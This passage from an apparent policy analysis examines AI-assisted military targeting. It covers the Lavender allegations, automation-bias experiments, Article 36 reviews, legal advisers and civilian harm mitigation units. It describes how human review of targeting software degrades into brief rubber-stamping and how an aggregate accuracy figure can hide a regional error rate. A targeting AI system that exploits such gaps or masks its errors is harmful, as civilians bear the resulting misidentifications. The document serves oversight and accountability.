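The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or try to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of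 military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target.

The denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, but he added that people make the final decisions.

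The 20-second figure is more doubtful. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. The directive and the testimony could both be accurate if the rules required an independent examination and some units skipped it.

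### Time per target

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts could finish in less than two days. At 30 minutes each, the same team would need 18,500 hours, or about five months. A five-minute check of whether each phone had changed hands, aimed at the most common mistake B. described, would take them about 3,100 hours, or 26 days.

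One of Abraham's sources defended the short reviews. He said that a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time, and that there was no time during a war to build a case against every target. He was probably right that nobody could properly examine 37,000 people in a few weeks, but the army also decided how long the list would be.

As another illustration, suppose ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts must check 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the pace at the start of the Iran war. If they take no breaks, they have 7,200 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes per target. That is probably enough for the four checks in the table, but too little to trace where each report came from. If two people have to examine every target separately, each has 3.6 minutes per target.

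However, staff vet many deliberate targets weeks or months before the day of the strike, so the last review often needs to cover only what has changed since then. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 targets have recent vetting and no new information, and each takes two minutes to confirm. The reviewers then have 54 minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if the folder shows when somebody last examined the evidence and what has arrived since. If a target is only marked "vetted", reviewers may give one last examined years ago the same two minutes as one studied carefully last week.

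### The USS Vincennes

Even with enough time, people can misjudge a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it in favor of one's own judgment, despite having evidence that the machine is more reliable. Writers have used the same disaster to illustrate both tendencies.

In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) calls automation bias a primary cause. In her account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with an Iranian fighter's icon, and the crew fired despite contradictory data, including the plane's size. Kahn and colleagues instead write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner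 and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The two accounts can't both be right about the label. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after takeoff, while crew members reported that it was descending. This fits the second account better, but it concerns the flight data and doesn't settle who or what assigned the icon. In both accounts, the ship had data that contradicted the decision to fire. It might have helped the captain to have one person responsible for reporting anything that didn't fit the label. General advice to trust the machine less, or more, would have been of little use.

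### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had supposedly completed extensive testing. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer an estimated 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. A little knowledge may therefore make people too trusting, but these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance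 on AI more than bias.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials in these rounds, including trials where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

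The cadets rejected correct recommendations about as often as the civilians did (44.4 percent of trials versus 45.1 percent), although some may simply have been confident in their first answer. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an unfounded assurance of testing would have had the same effect.

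*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers watched clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger approached with, for example, a rifle or a camera. Some clips carried correct AI-style labels, some carried wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference to whether participants shot, though with only 81 people the study could have missed a small effect. The researchers think participants trusted their own eyes, which is plausible.

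People who are less sure of what they saw seem easier to sway. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random advice from a robot reduced the accuracy of threat identifications by about 20 percent. Participants whose first answer was wrong tended to be less confident and more willing to change it. They were also more reluctant to change an identification from civilian ally to enemy than from enemy to civilian ally, which would offer civilians some protection. A commander reading a folder about a closed building is probably more like the unsure participants than like a cadet watching a man with a rifle.

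*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest recent study with military personnel, found that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica they built of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026) says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but calls for caution because this is a single study.

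A lower approval rate for AI targets is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests, but it doesn't mean they are identifying the incorrect targets, since they may be rejecting correct and incorrect ones alike. And if explanations make officers more willing to approve AI targets, someone still has to check whether they approve the right ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, suggests that a richer interface may not help reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes. People accepted 67.8 percent of correct AI advice with a sparser interface and 77.4 percent with a richer one, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. If reviewers with these rates received 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, they would approve 666 with the sparser interface, including 56 wrong ones, and 761 with the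 richer one, including 65 wrong ones. Either way, about 8.5 percent of the approved targets would be wrong, compared with 10 percent before review. The rates come from a different task and wouldn't carry over exactly, but the calculation shows that reviewers can reject hundreds of targets and still only slightly reduce the share that are wrong.

Generative AI adds another difficulty because it can supply an answer when nobody knows the right one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment. Participants gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. This effect could be dangerous in a commander, for whom suspending judgment means delaying a strike and asking for more intelligence. Rewarding accuracy helped somewhat, and participants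 sought advice less and answered more accurately. B. described a different incentive, saying that his superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct errors when a correction took extra work. Officers will probably also correct fewer errors if a targeting platform lets them accept a detection in three clicks but requires a written explanation to reject one.

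*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where specialists did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found stronger effects used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. This is somewhat reassuring about military officers, who do have a stake and mostly take it seriously.

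None of these experiments, though, had officers spend weeks approving targets from a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Similarly, B. said his unit checked Lavender's results at first but stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time.

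### The case that AI improves judgment

People make terrible targeting errors without AI. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. A system that could reliably tell a farmer's truck from a fighter's would save many lives. Tired and angry people also judge poorly. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

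AI might also give officers more time to think. For example, if a model screens 10,000 images overnight, an analyst can spend the morning on the ten most relevant. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, "in a perfect world", software would handle technical details and leave people free for larger choices, such as compliance with the law. *Prediction and Judgment*, published in *International Security*, argues that good data and clear human judgment become more valuable as machines make prediction easier.

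The commanders who set the pace decide whether the analyst gets that morning. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At 50 a day, the ten reviewers in the earlier calculation would have almost two and a half hours for each target, compared with 7.2 minutes at 1,000 a day. Two and a half hours is ample for most questions a commander might ask. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that judgment may become a procedural step when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. The public record so far supports her warning. According to RUSI, the evidence suggests that the Israeli military used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. In the Iran war, American officials have mostly praised the speed and number of strikes.

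The claim that AI improves target identification is also unproven. Human analysts did better than Maven in the 2024 Army evaluations. A person working with a current model may outperform either alone, but no armed force has published results showing this for real targets.

Researchers could test whether AI support helps officers judge targets. They could give officers folders from past strikes with known outcomes, provide AI support for a randomly chosen half, and allow everyone the same time. They would need to count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because an officer who rejects everything never approves a bad target. Commanders could also slip folders with deliberate errors into a training queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

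Records from real operations would show whether reviewers use the time saved by the software to exercise judgment. Useful measures include the minutes spent on each target before and after a unit adopts the software, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject, and how often they ask for new imagery. If a system has a known error rate of 10 percent and reviewers reject almost none of its recommendations, they are catching few of its errors. CSET recommends that units share performance data with independent testers and appoint officers to document both system flaws and user mistakes.

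The most persuasive result would be a lower rate of misidentification among actual strikes. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 430 strikes with AI support and 430 comparable ones without it. At the pace of the Iran war, US forces would hit that many targets in less than three days, but finding out who was in each building would take much longer.

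## What military legal advisers can check

Military lawyers examine AI-assisted strikes at two points that may be years apart. Before a force starts using a new weapon, lawyers conduct a weapons review to determine whether its use would be unlawful. They can ask for test results covering thousands of detections, which a commander approving a strike rarely sees. During operations, legal advisers tell commanders whether particular strikes would be lawful. They usually work from the same target folder as the commander, so any mistakes in it can mislead both.

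### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. When the protocol was being drafted in the 1970s, some states wanted an international mechanism to judge new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. The idea won little support, so each state reviews its own.

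Reviewers check whether a treaty or other specific rule bans or restricts a weapon, and then whether its normal use would break a general rule, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. They can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist for its use. A reviewer could also restrict a detection model to open desert, or require a second source for every target it finds.

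Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they need to understand the test results, and with AI, understanding them may not be enough. Buchan points out that a model may do well in tests without its developers being able to explain why, so its success may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy might also disguise things to mislead the model, for instance by making it mistake a school bus for a military transport. If the engineers can't satisfy reviewers on these points, reviewers may have to impose strict conditions or refuse approval.

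More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to review weapons, according to a 2019 article cited by Buchan. The United States and Israel have not joined. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even though it is outside the protocol. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews were the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, and Buchan counts it among the countries that conduct them. But according to an article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, Israel has not adopted review procedures, though the United States has. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't easily check which account is right.

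Both countries may have a duty to review weapons even if Article 36 doesn't bind them. They have ratified the Geneva Conventions, whose shared first article obliges states to respect the conventions and ensure that others respect them. Buchan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) think this requires a legal review of new weapons. Buchan considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, because it covers only the law of armed conflict and begins only shortly before a force uses the weapon.

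### Whether targeting software needs a review

The protocol doesn't define "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether the terms cover software that recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons. Buchan uses a common definition of means as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He concludes that Lavender qualifies even though people make the final decision. So do two other Israeli systems: Gospel, which identifies buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify.

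In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) analyze a fictional system that recommends strikes to a commander. It comes from a set of teaching cards that a British defense laboratory helped to develop. In their view, the system isn't a means of attack, because no weapon needs it to work. It isn't a method of attack either, because the commander makes a decision between the recommendation and the strike. They think it could reasonably count as a method if other units struck whatever it recommended without such a decision.

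Sari and Evans are interpreting the rules on precautions in attack, but their reasoning, if applied to Article 36, would exempt most decision-support software from review. That reasoning depends heavily on the commander's decision adding something to the software's output. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, as one described doing with Lavender, still makes a decision before the strike, but the choice of target comes almost entirely from the software.

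The ICRC took a broader view in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, calling for legal reviews of decision-support software that is part of a weapon system or of the process in which a force expects to use one. It also recommended that states consider reviewing, at least as good practice, all decision-support software used in decisions to use force or detain people. It said the reviews should consider how people use the software, including automation bias.

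This last recommendation could make a large difference. A review covers a system's expected use, which includes how many targets an officer will have to check each hour. A model with a 10 percent error rate might be acceptable if an analyst spends an hour investigating each name, but not if the analyst has 20 seconds. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review, because the problem lay less in their design than in how the Israeli military used them. A reviewer who examined only the software would probably have missed that problem.

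Individual states tend to start from the weapon when deciding what to review. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that a review of a missile system must include a targeting sensor that forms a critical part of it. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 Army regulation limits the term "weapon system" to the weapon and the components that directly injure people or damage property. Maven would probably fall outside that definition, much as it seems to fall outside most of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon could therefore follow its own review policy without having a lawyer examine Maven as a whole. A lawyer may have examined it anyway, but the Pentagon has published no such review.

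The broader reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, because a model that mislabels a truck endangers the driver just as much whether it runs inside a missile or on a server. That reading needs a limit, since planners also use weather forecasts and spreadsheets. Buchan's test, which covers software that helps to identify enemy forces or buildings for attack, seems workable.

### When the software changes after a review

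A legal review covers only the version of a system that the reviewer examined. Buchan would require a new review after a "material change" but considers continuous review unnecessary. Under that standard, lawyers would have to review network-defence software again if a force modified it to attack an enemy's network, but not a drone that engineers made lighter to save fuel. British policy calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability, while Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The ICRC wants an updated review whenever a force uses decision-support software in a new way or modifies it in a way that changes its function or effects.

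A change in how a system is used may be easy to overlook because it doesn't require changing the code. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a legal review of Maven as a video-analysis tool would not have covered its later use for targeting. They also argue that a single review before deployment is no longer enough for models that keep changing.

Reviewers can also find it hard to tell whether an update is material. Suppose that four fifths of a model's test detections come from deserts and one fifth from ports. The old version is right 90 percent of the time in deserts and 80 percent in ports, or 88 percent overall. The new version is right 96 percent of the time in deserts but only 60 percent in ports, or 88.8 percent overall. The vendor could truthfully report a slight improvement, although the error rate in ports has doubled from 20 to 40 percent. The reviewer would have to ask for results by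 type of terrain to notice the change.

If the Pentagon keeps to its 30-day limit for adopting new frontier models, reviewers may have little time to ask for test results, and its depleted testing offices may have none to give them. Under Article 36, a state that buys a system must conduct its own review rather than rely on the vendor's assurance. Buchan notes that Britain does so even when another country's forces already use the equipment.

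Government lawyers may also first see a system when changes are already expensive. Sari and Evans describe how companies increasingly develop military AI with private money and then offer governments a finished product. Article 36 places no duty on a company working independently, so the ministry may have to choose between a costly redesign and the risk of breaking the law. Sari and Evans complain that Britain's JSP 936 gives developers little help with this, since it has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

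### Legal advice in the operations center

Article 82 of the same protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. It doesn't require a lawyer to approve each strike. The United States isn't bound by Article 82 but assigns judge advocates to its commands as a matter of policy.

A lawyer reviewing a deliberate target may have the target folder for days and can send questions to the analysts. For a dynamic target, the lawyer is often in the operations center, watching the same live video as the commander and answering within minutes. In both cases, the lawyer works mainly from the folder, the rules of engagement, the result of a no-strike search, the collateral damage estimate and the intelligence staff's answers to questions.

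Suppose a folder describes a walled compound as a fuel depot for an armored brigade. The database entry dates from last year. Drone video from last week shows tanker trucks at the gate, and a model has labeled them "military fuel vehicles". A language model has summarized this as "active fuel depot, multiple sources". A strike would cause an estimated three civilian casualties by day or one at night, when the workers have gone home.

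To apply the rule of distinction, the lawyer considers whether the compound is a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. A brigade's fuel depot meets both conditions. As a precaution, the lawyer recommends a night strike to reduce the expected harm. One expected civilian casualty doesn't seem excessive compared with stopping an armored brigade, so the strike also appears proportionate. The lawyer advises that the strike would be lawful, which is correct on these facts.

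But the brigade left in the spring. The tankers deliver drinking water that an aid group now stores in the compound, and 30 displaced people sleep there. The compound is a civilian object, so nobody may attack it, and a strike would bring no military advantage to weigh against casualties. The lawyer's precaution has also moved the strike to the hours when most people are inside. A second lawyer with the same folder would probably have given the same advice.

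The lawyer could still have caught the mistake by asking when anyone last confirmed that the brigade was there, or whether the "multiple sources" were independent. Lawyers are well placed to notice a missing date, a conclusion without evidence or an expired approval. If the rules of engagement call for two sources and the folder contains one, a lawyer can say so. But lawyers generally can't tell a water tanker from a fuel tanker any better than the commander can, and they depend on an analyst to do it.

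A false estimate can also lead a lawyer to skip the proportionality assessment. Sari and Evans explain that the proportionality rule applies only when the people planning an attack expect it to harm civilians. If software wrongly shows that nobody is near a target, there is no expected harm to weigh.

### How much certainty the law requires

A strike on a civilian building isn't automatically a violation. The law judges commanders by what they knew or could reasonably have found out, and Woodcock and Dorsey stress that this includes what they should have known. The law allows for honest and reasonable mistakes, but relying on the database would be much harder to defend if analysts had already warned that it was out of date.

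How certain an attacker must be also depends on the situation. Sari and Evans compare a headquarters that attacks a planned target at a time of its own choosing with a patrol that walks into an ambush. The headquarters must do more to verify its target because it is able to. In AI-assisted campaigns, the shortage of time often comes from the force's own pace rather than the enemy. A lawyer reviewing the fuel depot strike could therefore reasonably ask why it can't wait a day.

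Lawyers have no agreed figure for how much certainty is enough. Sari and Evans note that a high level of certainty could mean a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Even an agreed figure would help only if the software's scores were reliable probabilities, and a lawyer can't establish that from one target folder.

On the British teaching card, the fictional system gave a commander faulty information about civilian movements, and the strike that followed caused excessive civilian harm, described on the card as a "tragic outcome". Sari and Evans think the commander almost certainly broke the law, assuming the commander trusted the system without good reason, didn't understand its reasoning and ignored other available information. They accept that commanders may rely on other people's testing of the software. Without testing they could rely on, staff would have to check the system's output by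 hand, which would remove much of the reason for having it.

If a weapons review approved a detection model only for deserts, a legal adviser could object when staff use it in a port. Some experts at a 2023 meeting cited by Buchan wanted users of autonomous weapons and their legal advisers to know the conditions and limits of each review. The same practice would make sense for targeting software. If there has been no review, or it is too secret for the adviser to read, the adviser has to judge the software from its output alone.

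### Why a score cannot settle proportionality

Judging whether the expected harm would be excessive requires comparing it with the military advantage, which a collateral damage estimate doesn't do. Sari and Evans argue that no formula can make this comparison, because it depends on context, and because harm and advantage have no common unit. They would let software estimate how many civilians a strike might affect, provided the commander checks that the estimate is reliable enough and makes the comparison. The ICRC notes that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, as one source of information among several.

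Suppose software rates the military value of each target from 0 to 100, divides the expected civilian casualties by that value and marks any score below 0.1 as proportionate. A missile launcher rated 60, with five expected civilian casualties, would score 0.083 and be marked proportionate.

The value of 60 is the weakest part of the calculation. Destroying the launcher may be worth a great deal if its crew is about to fire on a city, and very little if the launcher has no missiles left. If the software assigns every launcher the same value, the score is the same in both cases. Whoever chose the limit of 0.1 also decided in advance how many civilian casualties to accept for a given target, a judgment the law leaves to the people planning the particular attack.

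The estimate of five is also ambiguous. It could mean that five workers are almost certainly present, or that there is a one in ten chance that 50 people are sheltering nearby. Both cases average five people, so they produce the same score. In the second case, an hour of surveillance might show whether anyone is there, and a careful commander would want to wait for it.

A passing score could also distract people from precautions. The law requires commanders to reduce civilian harm where feasible, even when the expected harm wouldn't be excessive. If a smaller weapon would destroy the launcher with one expected casualty instead of five, the commander should normally use it. But once the original plan has passed, a busy staff may see no reason to look for alternatives.

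Two commanders may reach different conclusions from the same facts, and without figures nobody may notice. A force could use its records to show a commander earlier strikes with similar advantage and expected harm, along with what actually happened. This would help the commander weigh advantage against harm, but the judgment would still be the commander's.

The main danger is that people tend to stay close to the first number they see, even when they have reason not to. A lawyer who opens a folder marked "0.083, proportionate" has to argue against a result that looks objective, perhaps with other targets waiting for review. Writing down a view before seeing any score would be safer.

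There is little public evidence that armed forces use language models to draft legal advice on strikes, but the models are an obvious way to save time. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that developers optimize them for fluency and completing patterns, not for legal reasoning or checking facts. If a model were given the false folder on the fuel depot, it could write a well-organized opinion that reaches the same wrong result as the human lawyer. The lawyer who signs that opinion might also read the folder less closely than one who had to write it. A model might be more useful if it only listed undated evidence and unsupported statements for the lawyer to follow up.

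### When the commander disagrees

A lawyer's objection doesn't normally stop a strike, because the commander decides. The commander can often resolve the objection by changing the plan, for example by choosing another weapon or waiting for new imagery. If the two still disagree, the lawyer can contact a more senior lawyer, who may raise the matter with a higher commander. But a strike on a dynamic target may be over before anyone senior has read the message.

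A commander can reject a legal adviser's objection, but has a reason to listen to it if someone records it. The commander then cannot claim that nobody mentioned the problem, which may matter if an investigator later looks into the strike.

US law forbids Defense Department officers and employees from interfering with judge advocates' ability to give commanders independent legal advice, but it doesn't oblige commanders to follow that advice. This is reasonable because a commander answers for the whole operation. Some legal objections are also really doubts about whether a strike is wise, so a lawyer with a veto would sometimes be making military decisions.

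Israel gives its military lawyers a stronger formal position. Advisers in the Military Advocate General's corps answer to their legal superiors, not to the commanders they advise, and the Israeli government has described the corps's legal opinions as binding on the military. But an officer quoted in +972 Magazine's Lavender investigation said that the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so much expected civilian harm. If that is right, senior lawyers made the important legal decision before anyone reviewed a particular target, and an adviser who objected to a strike within the approved limits would have been contradicting them. The Military Advocate General also oversees military prosecutions, and so may have to consider cases about strikes that the corps's own advice permitted.

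### The independence and number of US military lawyers

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to JURIST's *JAG Firings Spark Concerns About US Military Legal Oversight* (2025). Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) mentions only the Army and Air Force dismissals and describes them as without cause. Hegseth said he dismissed the lawyers because they could be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", according to Defense One (2026). In March 2025 he commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's legal corps.

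This reason should worry anyone who relies on legal advisers to catch unlawful strikes, because part of an adviser's job is to delay an order until someone answers a legal question. In September 2025, Hegseth promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", according to the ABA Journal.

In March 2026 he ordered what he called a "ruthless" review of the military's legal offices. He said they had grown "bloated, duplicative" over more than 20 years (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The formal order, issued under the Pentagon's newer name, the Department of War, is more restrained. *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026) cites duplicated work, unclear reporting lines and uniformed lawyers doing jobs that civilians could do. It gave the services 45 days to report and up to six months to make changes.

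Parts of the order could improve legal advice on strikes. It leaves operational law and the law of armed conflict with judge advocates and moves work such as real estate and patents to civilian lawyers, which may give judge advocates more time to learn about targeting. It also requires any changes to preserve the judge advocates' independence, and it makes higher ranks possible for the services' top lawyers and for the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

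Critics doubt this is the real aim. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) reported fears among current and former judge advocates that Hegseth would gut legal oversight. The attorney Sean Timmons told Federal News Network (2026) that the intent was to "thin out the ranks considerably" and get people to retire. In May, Hegseth set up another panel, saying the legal system needed a more comprehensive examination.

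The Pentagon complains that commanders have too few lawyers, yet it has had roughly 600 military lawyers serve as immigration judges or special assistant US attorneys, according to *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026). In *Why It's Wrong to Involuntarily Mobilize Reserve JAGs for Immigration Cases*, Turley and Ewers (2026) argue that federal law allows the government to call up reservists against their will only to provide forces for war or national emergencies. In June, Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on assigning military lawyers to civilian jobs, according to *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026). A separate bipartisan proposal would have Congress's audit office study how these assignments affect readiness and morale, according to *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military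 lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026).

It is less clear that these postings have left too few lawyers to review strikes. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, half an hour of legal review for each would take 170 hours, which about 14 lawyers could cover in 12-hour shifts. A day with 1,000 targets would require about 42 lawyers, or 7 percent of the 600, although many of the 600 may have had no training in targeting. If the Pentagon wanted lawyers to have half an hour per target, it could almost certainly find enough of them.

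Experience and willingness to object are harder to replace. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was retiring, after several senior commanders had left their posts before the end of their usual terms. His retirement may be unrelated to the dismissals, but a younger judge advocate who has watched several senior lawyers leave could easily conclude that objecting hurts a career. That lawyer would still attend the meetings and read the folders, but might not ask when anyone last checked that the brigade was there.

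## What civilian harm mitigation units can check

In the fuel depot example, none of the analyst, the lawyer and the commander knew that an aid group had moved into the compound. A civilian harm mitigation unit has the job of finding out such things. Its staff try to foresee, reduce, record and learn from harm to civilians. They can gather information about civilians before anyone nominates a target, so they depend less on the target folder than lawyers and commanders do. The best-documented program is American, and the Pentagon cut most of it in 2025, before the Iran war.

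### Before a strike

The staff start by mapping where civilians live, study, shop and get medical treatment, and how this changes with the time of day and the season. ProPublica describes this mapping, and an analysis of the risks to civilians, as part of the US program's work before strikes. For the fuel depot, the staff could have compared the target database with aid groups' lists of their own sites, or with maps of where displaced people had settled. Asking about a single compound might reveal that it was a target, so asking for every site in the district would be safer.

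Some of the places on this map are on the no-strike list, which restricts attacks on them. The Joint Chiefs' 2012 instruction covers places such as schools, hospitals, religious sites and refugee camps. A listed place can lose its protection if enemy forces use it for military purposes. Intelligence and targeting staff usually keep the list, and harm mitigation staff can supply additions and corrections.

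A search finds only the places that somebody has entered. Suppose a city has 400 schools and clinics, and 20 of them are missing from the list. A search around one of those 20 returns nothing, as it would if no school or clinic were there, and the officer reasonably concludes that the target has passed the check. The missing sites probably include many of the newest ones, such as a clinic that opened last month in a former barracks.

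Even a small team could estimate before a war how many entries in a target database are wrong. If the database has 2,000 entries for buildings, the staff could pick 60 at random and compare each with recent imagery and outside records. At half an hour per entry, this would take 30 hours. If six descriptions were wrong, the full database would probably contain between 100 and 400 wrong entries, and a commander could order a wider review before approving targets from it.

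The staff can also act as a red team, a group that argues against the accepted view, to challenge the assumptions in a target folder. For instance, they can ask how the trucks at the depot would look different if they carried water. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the civilian-protection program's staff sometimes played this role and pushed back on strikes. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), Central Command brought red team analysts and specialists on the civilian environment into its targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen.

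### During a campaign and afterwards

Once strikes begin, harm mitigation staff can look for repeated mistakes, which are easier to spot when one team holds all the records. Suppose forces strike 300 vehicles that a model labeled as fuel trucks, and 15 of them (5 percent) were carrying water. If outside reports reveal a third of these mistakes, a team with all the records will see five destroyed water trucks and have good reason to suspect the model. If five headquarters keep separate records, each may see only one and treat it as an isolated mistake.

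The unit has to pass the information to somebody who can act on it. It might ask the software's program office to retrain the model, ask intelligence staff to correct a database entry, or advise commanders to require a second source for every "fuel truck". Without such a change, the same error can recur in a new target folder the next day.

After a strike, the staff record harm, collect reports from people outside the armed forces and help establish what happened. They may also interview survivors. In November 2024, Central Command presented a case study of its first interview under the program with someone its operations had harmed. The Department of War says the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the program's expert hub, helped the command assess whether the person was a civilian, advised it on interviewing a traumatized witness and put it in touch with aid and human rights groups.

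### Errors they are likely to find or miss

Civilian harm mitigation units are best placed to find stale database entries, protected sites missing from the no-strike list, wrong estimates of how many people are in a building, and labels that a model repeatedly gets wrong. In each case they can compare the software's output with information that didn't come from the targeting system.

Civilian harm mitigation staff are much less likely to find that a particular man isn't a militant. The evidence about him may be intercepted calls they aren't allowed to access, and aid groups rarely know who belongs to an armed group. The staff could still notice that strikes on suspected militants keep hitting family homes at night. Dynamic targets are also difficult to check, because a commander may approve a strike before anyone can consult an outside source. For these targets, a good map of the area, prepared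 in advance, would help more than a large staff would.

Civilian harm mitigation units advise commanders, who can overrule them. They have less support than military lawyers, who can turn to senior lawyers and have a law protecting their independent advice. A harm mitigation officer mostly depends on a commander who wants to hear objections and has included that officer in the discussion.

### The US action plan, Instruction 3000.17 and the laws behind them

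The program began with a law that Congress passed for the 2019 budget year, now attached to section 134 of title 10 of the US Code. It requires the Pentagon to name a senior civilian official to take responsibility for its policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance. The policy must cover matters such as recording and investigating allegations and sharing lessons. Hunke, of the nonprofit Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), points out that work on an instruction to carry out the law started in January 2020, under the first Trump administration.

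In August 2022 the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives, 133 actions and a deadline of September 2025. The plan drew heavily on nine earlier studies, and congressional auditors found that it included 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations. It called for specialists at the commands, better knowledge of civilians in targeting, measures against misidentification and bias, and a shared database of civilian harm.

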